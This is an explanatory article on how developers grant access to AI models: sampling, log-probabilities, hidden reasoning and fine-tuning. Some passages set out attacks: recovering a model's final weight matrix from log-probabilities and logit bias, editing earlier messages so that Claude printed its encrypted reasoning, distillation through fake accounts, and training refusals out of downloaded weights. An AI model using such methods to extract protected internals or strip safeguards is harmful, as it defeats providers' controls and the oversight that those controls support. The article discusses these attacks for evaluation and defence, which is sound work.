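# Access styles for AI models: sampling, inspecting, fine-tuning and modifying

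## The parts of an AI model and what it means to grant access to them

Access to an AI model means the ways a person or organisation can use it, look inside it or change it. The company that develops a model decides most of this by choosing which parts to share, with whom and on what terms. The public may get a chat window, and an outside laboratory may also see the probabilities behind each answer, while only the company's staff can copy the model. These choices determine who can study a model and who can remove its safeguards. Researchers have terms for describing these choices, but understanding them requires knowing the parts of a model. The quickest way to learn the parts is to follow one prompt through a language model.

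### From prompt to answer

A language model takes in text and produces more text. When a user types "The capital of France is", software first cuts the text into tokens, the units of text that the model processes. A short, common word is usually a single token, but a longer one may be split into several. For example, "computation" might become "com", "put" and "ation" (Bucknall and Trager, 2023, *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*).

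The tokens then pass, as lists of numbers, through a neural network made of many layers of small calculating units. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. ("Parameters" also covers a few other numbers the network learns, but people mostly use the two words interchangeably.) *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that most leading models share one network design, the transformer. Its distinctive mechanism, attention, sets how much the processing of one token draws on the others. The weights stay the same across prompts and users. Anyone with a copy of the weights, knowledge of the architecture (the plan of layers and connections) and enough computing power can run the model.

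Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes, layer by layer, for a particular input. If the user asks about Spain instead, the activations change but the weights stay the same.

The last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the logits *z* into probabilities *p*:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

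In a toy vocabulary of three tokens, "Paris", "Lyon" and "cheese", logits of 5, 3 and 1 give probabilities of about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Software picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and sends the longer text through the network again to get the next token. Somebody who sees only the word "Paris" cannot tell whether its probability was 0.867 or 0.999 without the logits or the logarithms of the probabilities (log-probabilities). A reasoning model also generates a chain of thought, the text of intermediate steps before its answer, which can be shared or withheld too.

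The weights get their values in training. The developer runs the model on a piece of existing text and measures how badly it predicted the next token. That measure of error is the loss, and for language models it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. In the toy example the loss is about 0.14 if the text goes on with "Paris" and about 2.14 if it goes on with "Lyon". The gradient then gives, for every weight, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. Training moves each weight *w* a small step the other way, with the step size set by a number *η*:

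$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples. Fine-tuning trains the resulting weights further, usually on much less data. Computing a gradient doesn't change the model, because the weights change only when someone uses the gradient to update them. A developer could therefore give an outsider access to gradients without letting them change the model.

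### The model and the system around it

Few users ever use a model on its own. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) propose the same distinction in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. For neural networks, they define the model as the trained parameters and architecture, and the system as the model plus further components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. European law makes a similar distinction. Under recital 97 of the EU's AI Act, available through *AI Act Documents*, a model is an essential component of a system but becomes a system only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. The European Commission infers from this that an AI agent will typically count as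 a system, because it usually has some kind of interface.

Other sources use the term "AI model" more loosely. Sun and colleagues found that a single 2024 memorandum from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, used it to mean a component of a system, a representation of something, a mapping from inputs to outputs, a simulation of the environment and a rule for choosing actions.

The line between model and system matters for access because many safeguards are part of the system. A filter that blocks dangerous questions is often separate software, so a person who obtains the weights does not obtain the filter. Remedies can also change the system without fixing a problem in the model. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, the model behind it at the time, and the service came back after OpenAI added disclosures.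 Sun and colleagues observe that those measures applied to the system, while the data may already have affected the model.

An application programming interface, or API, lets a program send requests to a model that stays on the provider's computers. It differs from a chat window mainly in that a researcher can automate requests, for example to send ten thousand prompts overnight. It may also offer settings and data that a chat window lacks.

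### Structured access

Debate about access to AI models used to centre on whether a laboratory should release its model or withhold it. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, thought the central question should instead be how developers structure access. Shevlane defines structured access as an arrangement in which the developer controls how people interact with an AI system, using technical and often bureaucratic methods. It is meant to prevent harmful use, whether or not the user intends harm, and to stop users from bypassing the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system. Developers who use structured access usually keep the weights on their own servers for this second purpose, because a user who has the weights can retrain the model to remove the restrictions.

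OpenAI was already doing something like this with GPT-3, which approved users could reach through an API and a web page but could not download. Shevlane explained why this arrangement could work where selective publication fails. A model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that people can use, so a developer can let people use it without giving them the file. Publishing only part of the model gives the developer much less control. When Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT, they worried about offensive outputs and held back the last piece of code, which produces the text. Users could not generate replies without that code, but those who found a substitute online had full use of the chatbot.

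A developer that runs the model itself can also narrow or withdraw access later. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that by the time people can see a technology's effects, they can no longer undo them.

The obvious objection is that this gives developers a great deal of power. Shevlane answers that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access, and adds that open release gives each user the freedom to use the technology but not a say in how others use it. The second point seems right. The first is a proposal and was not the practice with GPT-3, where OpenAI decided for itself which uses to permit.

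Shevlane expected that interfaces would in time let trusted researchers study a model's internals from a distance, but left open how much access such work needs. Bucknall and Trager took up that question. They went through 66 papers on AI safety, interviewed 12 researchers and sorted the forms of access into five categories:

- Sampling is giving the model an input and receiving its output, sometimes with logits or with control over how the software picks tokens.
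- Fine-tuning is training the model further, which changes its weights.
- Inspecting is observing or computing on the weights, activations or gradients without changing them.
- Modifying is changing the internals directly, for example by setting some activations to zero while the model runs.
- "Meta" is their label for what surrounds the model, such as its training data, its earlier versions and facts about how the developer built it.

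They wrote with transformer language models in mind and warned that the scheme would fit other kinds of system only in part.

### Aspects, styles and groups

The five categories describe what someone can do or obtain, but not who that person is. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) defines three terms that cover both. A model aspect is a part of a model, or information about it, that a developer can share or withhold. The term is deliberately broad and includes training data and outputs, which are not part of the model in the narrow sense of weights plus architecture. An access style is access to a model aspect under specific permissions or usage restrictions. An access group is a set of people who get the same access, such as company staff, government institutes, trusted auditors, the research community or the public.

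Kembery and colleagues name sampling, inspecting, fine-tuning and modifying as access styles. Their list does not include "meta", which fits better under aspects because a training dataset is something to share rather than a way of interacting with a model. Their definition makes permissions part of the style, so sampling with a daily limit and sampling without one are, strictly, two styles. In practice it is easier to use "sampling" for the interaction and treat the limit as a condition attached to it.

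An invented example shows the terms at work. Suppose a developer offers one model in three ways.

| Offer | Access group | Model aspects | Access styles | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chat | Anyone with an account | Outputs | Sampling, by hand | Usage rules, with filters switched on |
| Evaluator's interface | One vetted testing organisation | Outputs, chain of thought, log-probabilities | Sampling, automated | A contract, a few weeks, some filters off |
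| Downloadable weights | Anyone who accepts the licence | Weights and architecture, and from them activations, logits and gradients | Sampling, fine-tuning, inspecting, modifying | A licence, with no means of recall |

Three people with different access to this model might want to know whether it could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The chat user gets a refusal and cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or has learned to decline. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how evaluators can distinguish a refusal from a real lack of ability by using "helpful-only" versions, which do not refuse, and by reading chains of thought. The person with the weights can try to train the refusals away without anyone monitoring the attempt. The evaluator's row shows more access than many outside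 evaluators have, since Charnock and colleagues report that many get little beyond inputs and outputs.

### Why "open or closed" is too coarse a question

People commonly describe models as open or closed, but each word covers several arrangements. Bengio and colleagues point out that most models called "open source" are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the weights but withholds the training data and code. Meta's Llama models also carry restrictive licence conditions. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. But Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, lists Pythia and OLMo among models published with their data and code, and places NVIDIA's Nemotron models in between, with much but not all of their data published.

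The term "closed" is also imprecise, and Bengio and colleagues apply it to four arrangements. Outsiders could not use Google's Flamingo at all, could use Midjourney v7 only through its own application, and could call Claude 4 from their own programs. The fourth arrangement lets customers fine-tune a model through an API. A safety researcher could do quite different work under each arrangement.

The usual spectrum from fully closed to fully open describes access better than a two-way split, but Kembery and colleagues object that it suggests usefulness rises steadily along it, and in the same way for every purpose. One service might offer fine-tuning but return only text, while another returns log-probabilities but doesn't offer fine-tuning. A hospital that wants to adapt a model to its own notes needs the first. An evaluator may prefer the second, because log-probabilities reduce the variance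 of test scores. Neither service is simply more open than the other. A single spectrum also doesn't show which group has access, and a model can be closed to the public while a government institute examines its activations.

People can also have permission to use a model but lack the practical ability to do so. *Beyond Release* (2025) divides access into resourcing, usability and utility, so it also considers whether people have the means to use what a developer has shared. One academic whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed needed to fine-tune a large model and was allowed to use the biggest downloadable ones, but found them too costly and complicated to work with.

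Kembery and colleagues note that users with access to one component of a model can sometimes extract information about another. Log-probabilities are the standard example. Charnock and colleagues cite work in which researchers used them to infer details of a model's size and architecture, so a developer that shares log-probabilities may also reveal part of the model's design.

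## Sampling from a model

Anyone who has typed a question into a chatbot and read the reply has sampled from a model. The word comes from statistics. Dobriban (2025), in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, defines a generative model as a way to draw an output *Y* from a learned probability distribution, given an input *x*:

$$Y \sim \hat{p}(\cdot \mid x)$$

Two people who send the same prompt can get different answers, so a single answer is weak evidence of what the model usually writes.

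### Three forms

Bucknall and Trager divide sampling into three forms. Basic sampling means sending prompts and receiving outputs in an automated way. A provider can also show users the logits or probabilities of the tokens. It can also let users choose the algorithm that picks each token and adjust its settings. A provider can offer one of these options without the other. In August 2023, for example, Anthropic and Google let customers adjust the algorithm but did not show them probabilities.

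A chat window doesn't strictly provide even basic sampling under a definition that requires automation. A person sending one prompt a minute by hand would need 500 hours to collect 30,000 answers.

Through an API, a program can also request a particular version of a model, which matters to anyone who collects samples over several weeks. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the name "chat-latest" points to the model ChatGPT currently runs for paying users. OpenAI regularly changes the model behind that name, and a researcher who used it across one of those changes would mix answers from two models. Bucknall and Trager recommended that providers keep old versions available to researchers after newer ones come out.

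### How software picks the next token

Temperature, written *T*, is a number by which the software divides every logit before it applies the softmax formula:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Take three tokens, A, B and C, with logits of 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Lowering the temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token, and raising it spreads probability across the others. A temperature of zero would make the formula divide by zero, so software instead always picks the token with the highest logit. This makes the output repeatable in principle but no more accurate, and Dobriban points out that a deterministic model can still be wrong.

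The probabilities at temperature 0.5 match those in the earlier "Paris", "Lyon" and "cheese" example, whose logits were 5, 3 and 1. Dividing the logits 2, 1 and 0 by 0.5 gives 4, 2 and 0, which are also spaced two apart. Only the gaps between logits affect the probabilities, so someone who sees every probability can work out the logits except for a constant added to all of them.

Two other common settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the *k* most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. With *k* = 2 and a temperature of 1, the software drops C, and the probabilities of A and B rise to about 0.73 and 0.27. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. With *p* = 0.8, it keeps A and B at temperature 1, because A alone reaches only 0.67. At temperature 0.5, it keeps only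 A. Top-p removes more tokens when one token is much more likely than the rest, while top-k always keeps the same number.

Both settings make some rare outputs impossible, which can mislead evaluators when the provider fixes the settings. A user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reported that OpenAI's interface had previously rejected any top-p value except 0.98. If so, the software discarded up to 2% of the probability at every step. An answer that depends on one very unlikely token would then usually be impossible to get, however many samples an evaluator drew, though an answer made of several fairly unlikely tokens could still appear.

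### Counting rare outputs

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain kind of request once in 10,000 times. If a million people send such a request, about 100 of them get the dangerous answer. An evaluator with basic sampling can only draw samples and wait. The chance of seeing the answer at least once in *n* independent samples is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Setting this to 0.95 with *p* = 0.0001 gives

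$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.0001)} \approx 29{,}956$$

or about 30,000 samples. For small probabilities the answer is always close to 3 divided by *p*. The same rule helps in reading a clean result: an evaluator who draws 1,000 samples and sees nothing bad has ruled out, with 95% confidence, only probabilities above about 0.3%.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists both models at $40 per million output tokens, so 30,000 answers of 500 tokens each cost about $600. Anthropic also charges for reasoning tokens, and 2,000 of those per answer would raise the total to $3,000. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna costs $0.50 per million output tokens, or $7.50 for the same number of 500-token answers. The cost grows in proportion to the rarity of the answer sought. Looking for a one-in-a-million answer takes a hundred times as many samples, which would cost $60,000 on Claude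 Fable 5.2 before any reasoning. One doctoral student told Bucknall and Trager in 2023 that experiments through OpenAI's API became expensive when the results had to be statistically significant.

Log-probabilities offer a shortcut if the evaluator knows exactly which string to look for. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt *x* and the tokens before it, so the logarithms add up:

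$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A string of four tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Each token's log-probability is about −2.30, and the total is about −9.21. An evaluator can calculate this without sampling, because the network can process a supplied text in one pass and compute the probability of the next token at every position. Even a rough estimate from sampling would take tens of thousands of samples.

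Whether a user can measure the probability of a chosen string depends on the interface. Bucknall and Trager describe three ways to return probabilities. The provider can give them for tokens the user names, which they call scoring; for the tokens the model generated; or for the few most likely tokens at each position. Only scoring lets the user measure any string directly. A list of the five most likely tokens leaves out the unlikely ones, which are often the ones an evaluator cares about.

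Some interfaces let a user write the opening words of the model's answer, which is called prefilling. An evaluator can then move through a string one token at a time and read the probability of each next token, as long as that token is on the list the interface returns. Even without probabilities, prefilling can show whether a model that normally refuses will continue an answer that has already begun. Claude Fable 5.2 rejects prefilled answers.

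Probabilities also have everyday uses. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer had used them to judge how confident a model was in answers based on retrieved documents. That stopped working when the developer moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini. A user without probabilities can estimate confidence by asking the same question twenty times and counting how often the answers agree, but this costs twenty times as much.

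Dobriban describes a more careful way to use such a score. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to decline to answer when it is least certain, but no more than 10% of the time. The company runs the model on 99 typical prompts, takes the negative log-probability of each answer as its score and sorts the scores. The 90th smallest becomes the threshold, and the chatbot declines whenever a new score is higher. If new prompts resemble the 99, a new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it exceeds the threshold 10% of the time. This guarantees how often the chatbot declines, but not that the answers it withholds are wrong, because a model can give a false answer a high probability.

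### Where scoring a string falls short

A log-probability applies to one exact string, but evaluators usually care about a class of outputs. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris." all mean the same thing, and the probability of a correct answer is the sum of the probabilities of all such strings. Harmful instructions have far more possible wordings. If a model could phrase them in 10,000 ways, each with a probability of 1 in 100 million, the total probability would be 1 in 10,000. An evaluator who scored only one wording would underestimate this total by a factor of 10,000.

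Scoring how likely a model is to produce a given text works well for questions about exact text, such as whether the model has memorised a particular paragraph or password. It is much less useful for finding out whether a model would ever explain how to do something, because nobody can list every wording of the explanation. For that, the evaluator has to draw samples and have a person or another model grade them.

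Reasoning models add a further difficulty. Such a model writes a chain of thought *c* before its answer *y*, so the probability of the answer is an average over all the chains it might have written:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, c)$$

Suppose a reasoning model decides to refuse in nearly every chain of thought but decides to comply in 1 of 10,000. An evaluator who scores the harmful answer after an ordinary, refusing chain will get a probability near zero and miss the 1 in 10,000 chance of compliance, which comes from chains the evaluator hasn't seen. Log-probabilities would still be useful, but one pass over the answer no longer measures how likely the answer is.

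An evaluator who can't use scoring might raise the temperature to make rare outputs more common. In the three-token example, raising it from 1 to 2 doubles the probability of C. The measured frequencies then apply to the model at temperature 2, not to the one ordinary customers use, but the method can still find an example of the bad behaviour, which is sometimes all the evaluator needs.

### What outputs give away

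Providers have reason to restrict sampling even when every answer is harmless, because a competitor can send a model many prompts, save the answers and train another model to reproduce them. This is called distillation, and its training step is ordinary fine-tuning on the collected answers. It gives the competitor an imitation of the model without access to the original weights.

Extra detail makes each example more informative. An imitator who gets probabilities along with an answer also learns how likely the original model was to give that answer and what the alternatives were. A chain of thought shows the intermediate steps of a solution, which the final answer may leave out.

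Probabilities can also expose part of the model itself. Carlini and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, with an attack that relied on the shape of the last layer. That layer takes a list of *d* numbers, the hidden vector *h*, and multiplies it by a matrix *W* to get one logit for every token in the vocabulary:

$$z = Wh$$

The vocabulary is much larger than *d*, typically tens of thousands of tokens against a few thousand numbers, so the logits cannot vary freely. If *h* were a single number, for example, every set of logits would be a multiple of the same list. One prompt might give 2, 1 and 0, and another 4, 2 and 0. To find *d*, an attacker collects the logits for more than *d* different prompts and makes each set a column of a matrix. The rank of that matrix, meaning the number of independent directions in which its columns vary, is at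 most *d* and in practice equals it, so the attacker learns the width of the model. The same calculation recovers *W*, up to an unknown linear transformation.

Commercial interfaces returned only the log-probabilities of the top few tokens, not the full set of logits. But OpenAI also let customers add a bias to any token's logit. Carlini and colleagues used the bias to push one group of tokens after another into the visible list, and so reconstructed the full set. They recovered the whole final matrix of two small OpenAI models for under $20, and found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. The attack recovered only one layer, which isn't enough to run the model, but it showed that two features, each harmless by itself, can leak weights when a provider offers them together.

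### From August 2023 to late 2026

Bucknall and Trager recorded what the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google interfaces offered on 10 August 2023, before any of the three companies sold a reasoning model. OpenAI gave customers the most access. They could see log-probabilities for up to five of the most likely next tokens, set the temperature and top-p, bias chosen tokens and penalise repetition. Anthropic offered temperature, top-k and top-p, and Google combined top-k with top-p.

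Most of these controls have since gone from the leading models. OpenAI's customers lost them with its first reasoning models. In *Does o1-mini officially support the "stop" parameter?*, a developer quoted OpenAI's documentation for the o1 generation, which listed temperature, top-p, log-probabilities, token bias and the repetition penalties as unsupported. The same applies to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026 without custom temperature, custom top-p or log-probabilities. (GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November.)

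OpenAI's smaller models are a partial exception. *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and log-probabilities from their requests unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. The controls therefore seem to remain available on models that can answer without reasoning first.

Even where log-probabilities remain, they haven't always worked. In the forum thread about GPT-5.2, a developer tested several earlier models with reasoning off. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 returned one, but gave a server error when the developer asked for two or more. Another user later got twenty alternatives from GPT-5.4, but the mini version still failed. These are users' reports, and the developers couldn't tell whether OpenAI had withdrawn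 the feature or had a bug.

Anthropic removed its sampling controls in steps. In 2025 it told customers who were moving to Claude Sonnet 4.5 to set temperature or top-p, but not both. By June 2026 customers could set almost nothing. AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, a page for customers who use the model through Amazon's cloud, lists temperature as fixed at 1.0, top-p as limited to at least 0.99 and below 1.0, and top-k as unavailable. A top-p of 0.99 removes at most the last 1% of probability, so it would remove nothing in the three-token example. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic tells developers to leave out all three settings.

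Google's Japanese-language guide to model settings, *モデル構成を使用してレスポンスを制御する*, similarly lists temperature, top-k, top-p and both repetition penalties as unsupported on the latest general-use Gemini models. Google didn't offer log-probabilities in August 2023 but added them later. The request format for Google Cloud's Vertex AI service includes fields for them, although not every model necessarily accepts those fields. Google's newer Interactions API lacks them. A developer who posts as LossFunctionary asked about the gap on Google's forum, in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, and was told that it was intended.

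| Provider | August 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Log-probabilities for up to five tokens; temperature, top-p, token bias, repetition penalties | GPT-6 Astra: no log-probabilities, no custom temperature or top-p |
| Anthropic | No log-probabilities; temperature, top-k, top-p | Claude Fable 5.2: developers must omit temperature, top-k and top-p; no prefilling |
| Google | No log-probabilities; top-k, top-p | Latest general-use Gemini models: no temperature, top-k, top-p or repetition penalties; no log-probabilities in the Interactions API |

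Customers have since gained other controls, mostly over how much a model reasons and what form its answer takes. Anthropic's models have an effort setting, and Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* describes a setting for the level of thinking. OpenAI introduced a verbosity setting for GPT-5. In its demonstration, the same request for a poem used 560 output tokens at the low setting and 1,288 at the high one. Customers can also supply a formal grammar, which restricts the model to strings that fit it. This comes close to Bucknall and Trager's third form, since the usual way to enforce a grammar is to rule out, at each step, every token that would break it.

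These controls are sensible for product developers but do little for a researcher who wants to know how likely an output is. For that purpose, customers of the leading closed models have less access than OpenAI's customers had in 2023. Someone who runs an open-weight model still has all three forms of sampling, because the logits and the software that picks the tokens are on their own machine.

### Reasoning that customers do not see

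Anthropic has similarly reduced access to its models' chain of thought. Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models returned a summary instead, as Anthropic's *Extended thinking* explained in 2025. Under the current rules in Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw text, and newer models also omit the summary unless the customer asks for it. Customers pay for all the reasoning tokens either way.

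A different model writes the summary. Anthropic says that the summary keeps the key ideas, but outsiders cannot check this without the original. A summary is probably good enough for a programmer working out why a request failed. It is less useful to an evaluator looking for signs of deception, because the only evidence might be a brief remark, which the summarising model could drop as a detail. Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer may not work either, because on several recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic may refuse such a request under the category "reasoning_extraction".

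Google returns only the final output by default, and its *Gemini thinking* explains how to switch on "thought summaries". OpenAI's published example response for GPT-5 contains an item marked as reasoning that has no readable text.

Anthropic has been open about its motive. Its *Preserved thinking* describes industrial-scale distillation, in which unauthorised developers use thousands of fake accounts to extract a model's abilities, especially its reasoning, to train their own models. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits this. The company argues that the resulting systems can gain dangerous abilities without the safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development. It also has an obvious commercial interest in stopping imitators, and its explanation doesn't separate the two motives. The technical claim doesn't depend on the motive, though, because a developer can train on a model's answers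 without copying its filters.

In a conversation of several turns, Anthropic returns the model's reasoning to the customer as an encrypted block. The customer sends the block back with the next message, and Anthropic's server decrypts it so the model can continue from its earlier thinking. Encryption alone didn't keep the reasoning hidden, because a customer could edit the part of the conversation that preceded the block and get Claude to print the decrypted reasoning as ordinary text.

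Anthropic therefore began checking that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If they differ, the request fails unless the customer has chosen to have the block removed instead. On Claude Fable 5.1 and three other models, the check covers only accounts opened since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, it covers all accounts. On some models, including those two, a block also works only in the account that created it or a linked one, so a distiller whose account Anthropic has closed cannot continue from saved transcripts in an unlinked account.

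The check also restricts honest customers. Anthropic acknowledges that developers have legitimate reasons to edit a conversation, such as shortening its history or changing the available tools, and it offers other ways to do both. But the check prevents an evaluator from testing how the model's behaviour changes when one earlier message is changed and its earlier reasoning stays the same. The check makes the most valuable training material harder to get, but it does not stop distillation from final answers, which customers must be able to read for the product to be useful.

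OpenAI changed the same part of its interface in November 2026, altering how it preserves reasoning when a customer edits the start of a conversation. The release note for GPT-6.2 mentions the change but gives no reason for it.

### Are log-probabilities outputs or internals?

Bucknall and Trager place logits and probabilities under sampling. They could reasonably go under inspecting instead, because scoring a string involves no sampling, and logits, much like activations, are numbers that the network computes on the way to its output. Dobriban calls access "gray box" when the provider returns probabilities along with the output.

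One way to distinguish sampling from inspecting is to ask whether a user could learn the same information from outputs alone, given enough samples. By this test, log-probabilities belong with sampling. Someone who sends the same prompt repeatedly can estimate the probability of each next token from how often it appears, provided that the provider hasn't cut off the unlikely ones. Log-probabilities save a lot of work, since estimating a probability of 1 in 10,000 with a relative standard error of 10% takes about a million samples. The activations of a middle layer can't be determined from outputs, because two networks can give identical outputs while computing quite different numbers on the way.

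By this test, log-probabilities belong with sampling. Raw logits give slightly more information, since they include an added constant that can't be recovered from any number of samples. A chain of thought is also an output, because the model generates it token by token like the answer, though it is often described as internal.

Classing something as an output doesn't show that it is safe to expose. Carlini and colleagues used log-probabilities to recover weights, which are internal to the model. A developer who classes log-probabilities as outputs therefore still has to work out what a customer could calculate from them, especially in combination with other settings.

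## Fine-tuning a model

Unlike sampling, fine-tuning changes the model, by training its existing weights further. A shop might fine-tune a model to sort customers' messages the way its staff do, and a safety researcher might do it to see how easily a model learns an unwanted behavior. Fine-tuning uses gradients to determine how the weights change, whereas someone who modifies a model sets the weights directly.

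Bucknall and Trager distinguish three forms of fine-tuning: supervised, with a custom loss, and with reinforcement learning. The forms differ mainly in how the training measures error.

### Learning from example answers

In supervised fine-tuning, the user supplies prompts together with the answers the model should have given. The loss is the same as in ordinary training, but it usually counts only the tokens of the answer. Thinking Machines Lab's *Loss Functions* shows how this works in Tinker, a training service from a company that OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, founded. Each token *y* has a multiplier *m*, which is 0 in the prompt and 1 in the answer:

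$$L = -\sum_t m_t \ln p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The model therefore learns to write the answers, not to imitate the customers' questions.

Suppose the shop's model must reply to each message with one word, "billing", "delivery" or "returns", and gives these words logits of 2, 1 and 0 for a certain message. The right word is "returns", which has a probability of 0.09, so the loss is 2.41. For simplicity, suppose also that each logit is a single weight. The gradient for each weight is its word's probability, with 1 subtracted for the right word, which gives 0.67, 0.24 and −0.91. With a step size of 1, training subtracts these gradients from the weights, which become 1.33, 0.76 and 0.91. The probability of "returns" rises to 0.30 and the loss falls to 1.22. In a real model, the steps are much smaller and can change billions of weights at once.

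### Writing one's own loss

With a custom loss, the user decides what counts as an error. Suppose messages that wrongly go to the billing department cost the shop more than other mistakes. The user could add a penalty for them:

$$L = -\ln p(\text{returns}) + 2\,p(\text{billing})$$

| | Billing | Delivery | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| After one step with the supervised loss | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
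| After one step with the penalty added | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

The penalty pushes "billing" down much further. It also makes "delivery" the most likely word for now, because the added term doesn't distinguish "delivery" from the right word, "returns". More steps would correct this, since the original term still pushes the model towards "returns".

Thinking Machines Lab's *Custom Loss Functions* has a subtler example, a multiple-choice question about the capital of France. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.3 to the right letter, B, 0.2 to the other three letters combined, and 0.5 to all other output. The ordinary loss is −ln 0.3, or 1.20. The custom loss first divides B's probability by the four letters' total of 0.5, which gives −ln 0.6, or 0.51. This trains the model to raise B's probability relative to the other letters without also training it to answer with a single letter.

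A provider can offer this without running the user's code. Tinker's server computes the log-probabilities, written *ℓ*, and sends them to the user's machine. That machine computes the loss and the rate at which it changes with each log-probability, and sends the rates back. The server can then work out the gradient for every weight by the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \sum_t \frac{\partial L}{\partial \ell_t}\,\frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial w}$$

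The answer is exact, but it takes 1.5 times the computation and up to three times as long. The company never receives the loss function itself.

With this method, the loss can depend only on the user's data and the log-probabilities. A researcher who wants to penalise a pattern in the activations therefore needs a copy of the weights or a more permissive service. Bucknall and Trager's category also covers "freezing", which means keeping chosen parts of the model fixed during training. Freezing restricts which weights change, so it fits loosely under the name "custom loss".

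Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is also hard to classify. The user supplies pairs of answers, one better than the other, and training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job* lists DPO as a method alongside supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning. OpenAI's customers can adjust how strongly the loss keeps the model close to its starting point, but OpenAI wrote the loss. Tinker's users can write the loss themselves, so DPO can be a custom loss there.

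### Learning from scores

Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A common form of the loss, which appears in RLHF Book's *Lecture 4*, multiplies the log-probability of each answer by its advantage *A*. In a simple version, the advantage is the answer's score *r* minus the average score for that prompt:

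$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i \ln p(y_i \mid x), \qquad A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

If one of four answers scores 1 and the others 0, the average is 0.25. The good answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each bad one −0.25, so the update makes the good answer more likely and the bad ones less likely. If all four fail or all four succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* therefore warns customers that the method cannot help a model that has a success rate of 0% or already has the highest possible score.

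A grader is easier to write than a custom loss because it only has to return a number, while a loss must be differentiable, meaning it changes smoothly enough for the software to compute a gradient. OpenAI's worked example trains a model to answer questions about a fictional company's security policy. Half the score depends on whether the model chose the right label ("yes", "no" or "needs review"), and the other half on GPT-4o's rating of the explanation, from 0 to 1. Customers can also write graders in Python. According to *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, the graders are fairly general in practice, but the service supports only single-turn tasks. This excludes much of what people now want from agents, which work through many steps and react to what happens.

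### Low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and the computer has to store a gradient and some running averages for each of them. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* puts the usual cost at about ten times as many chips as sampling from the same model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the leading way to avoid this. It leaves each original weight matrix *W* alone and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product it adds on:

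$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

Here *γ* is a fixed scaling factor. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows (a "rank" of 8), together they hold 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. *B* starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins.

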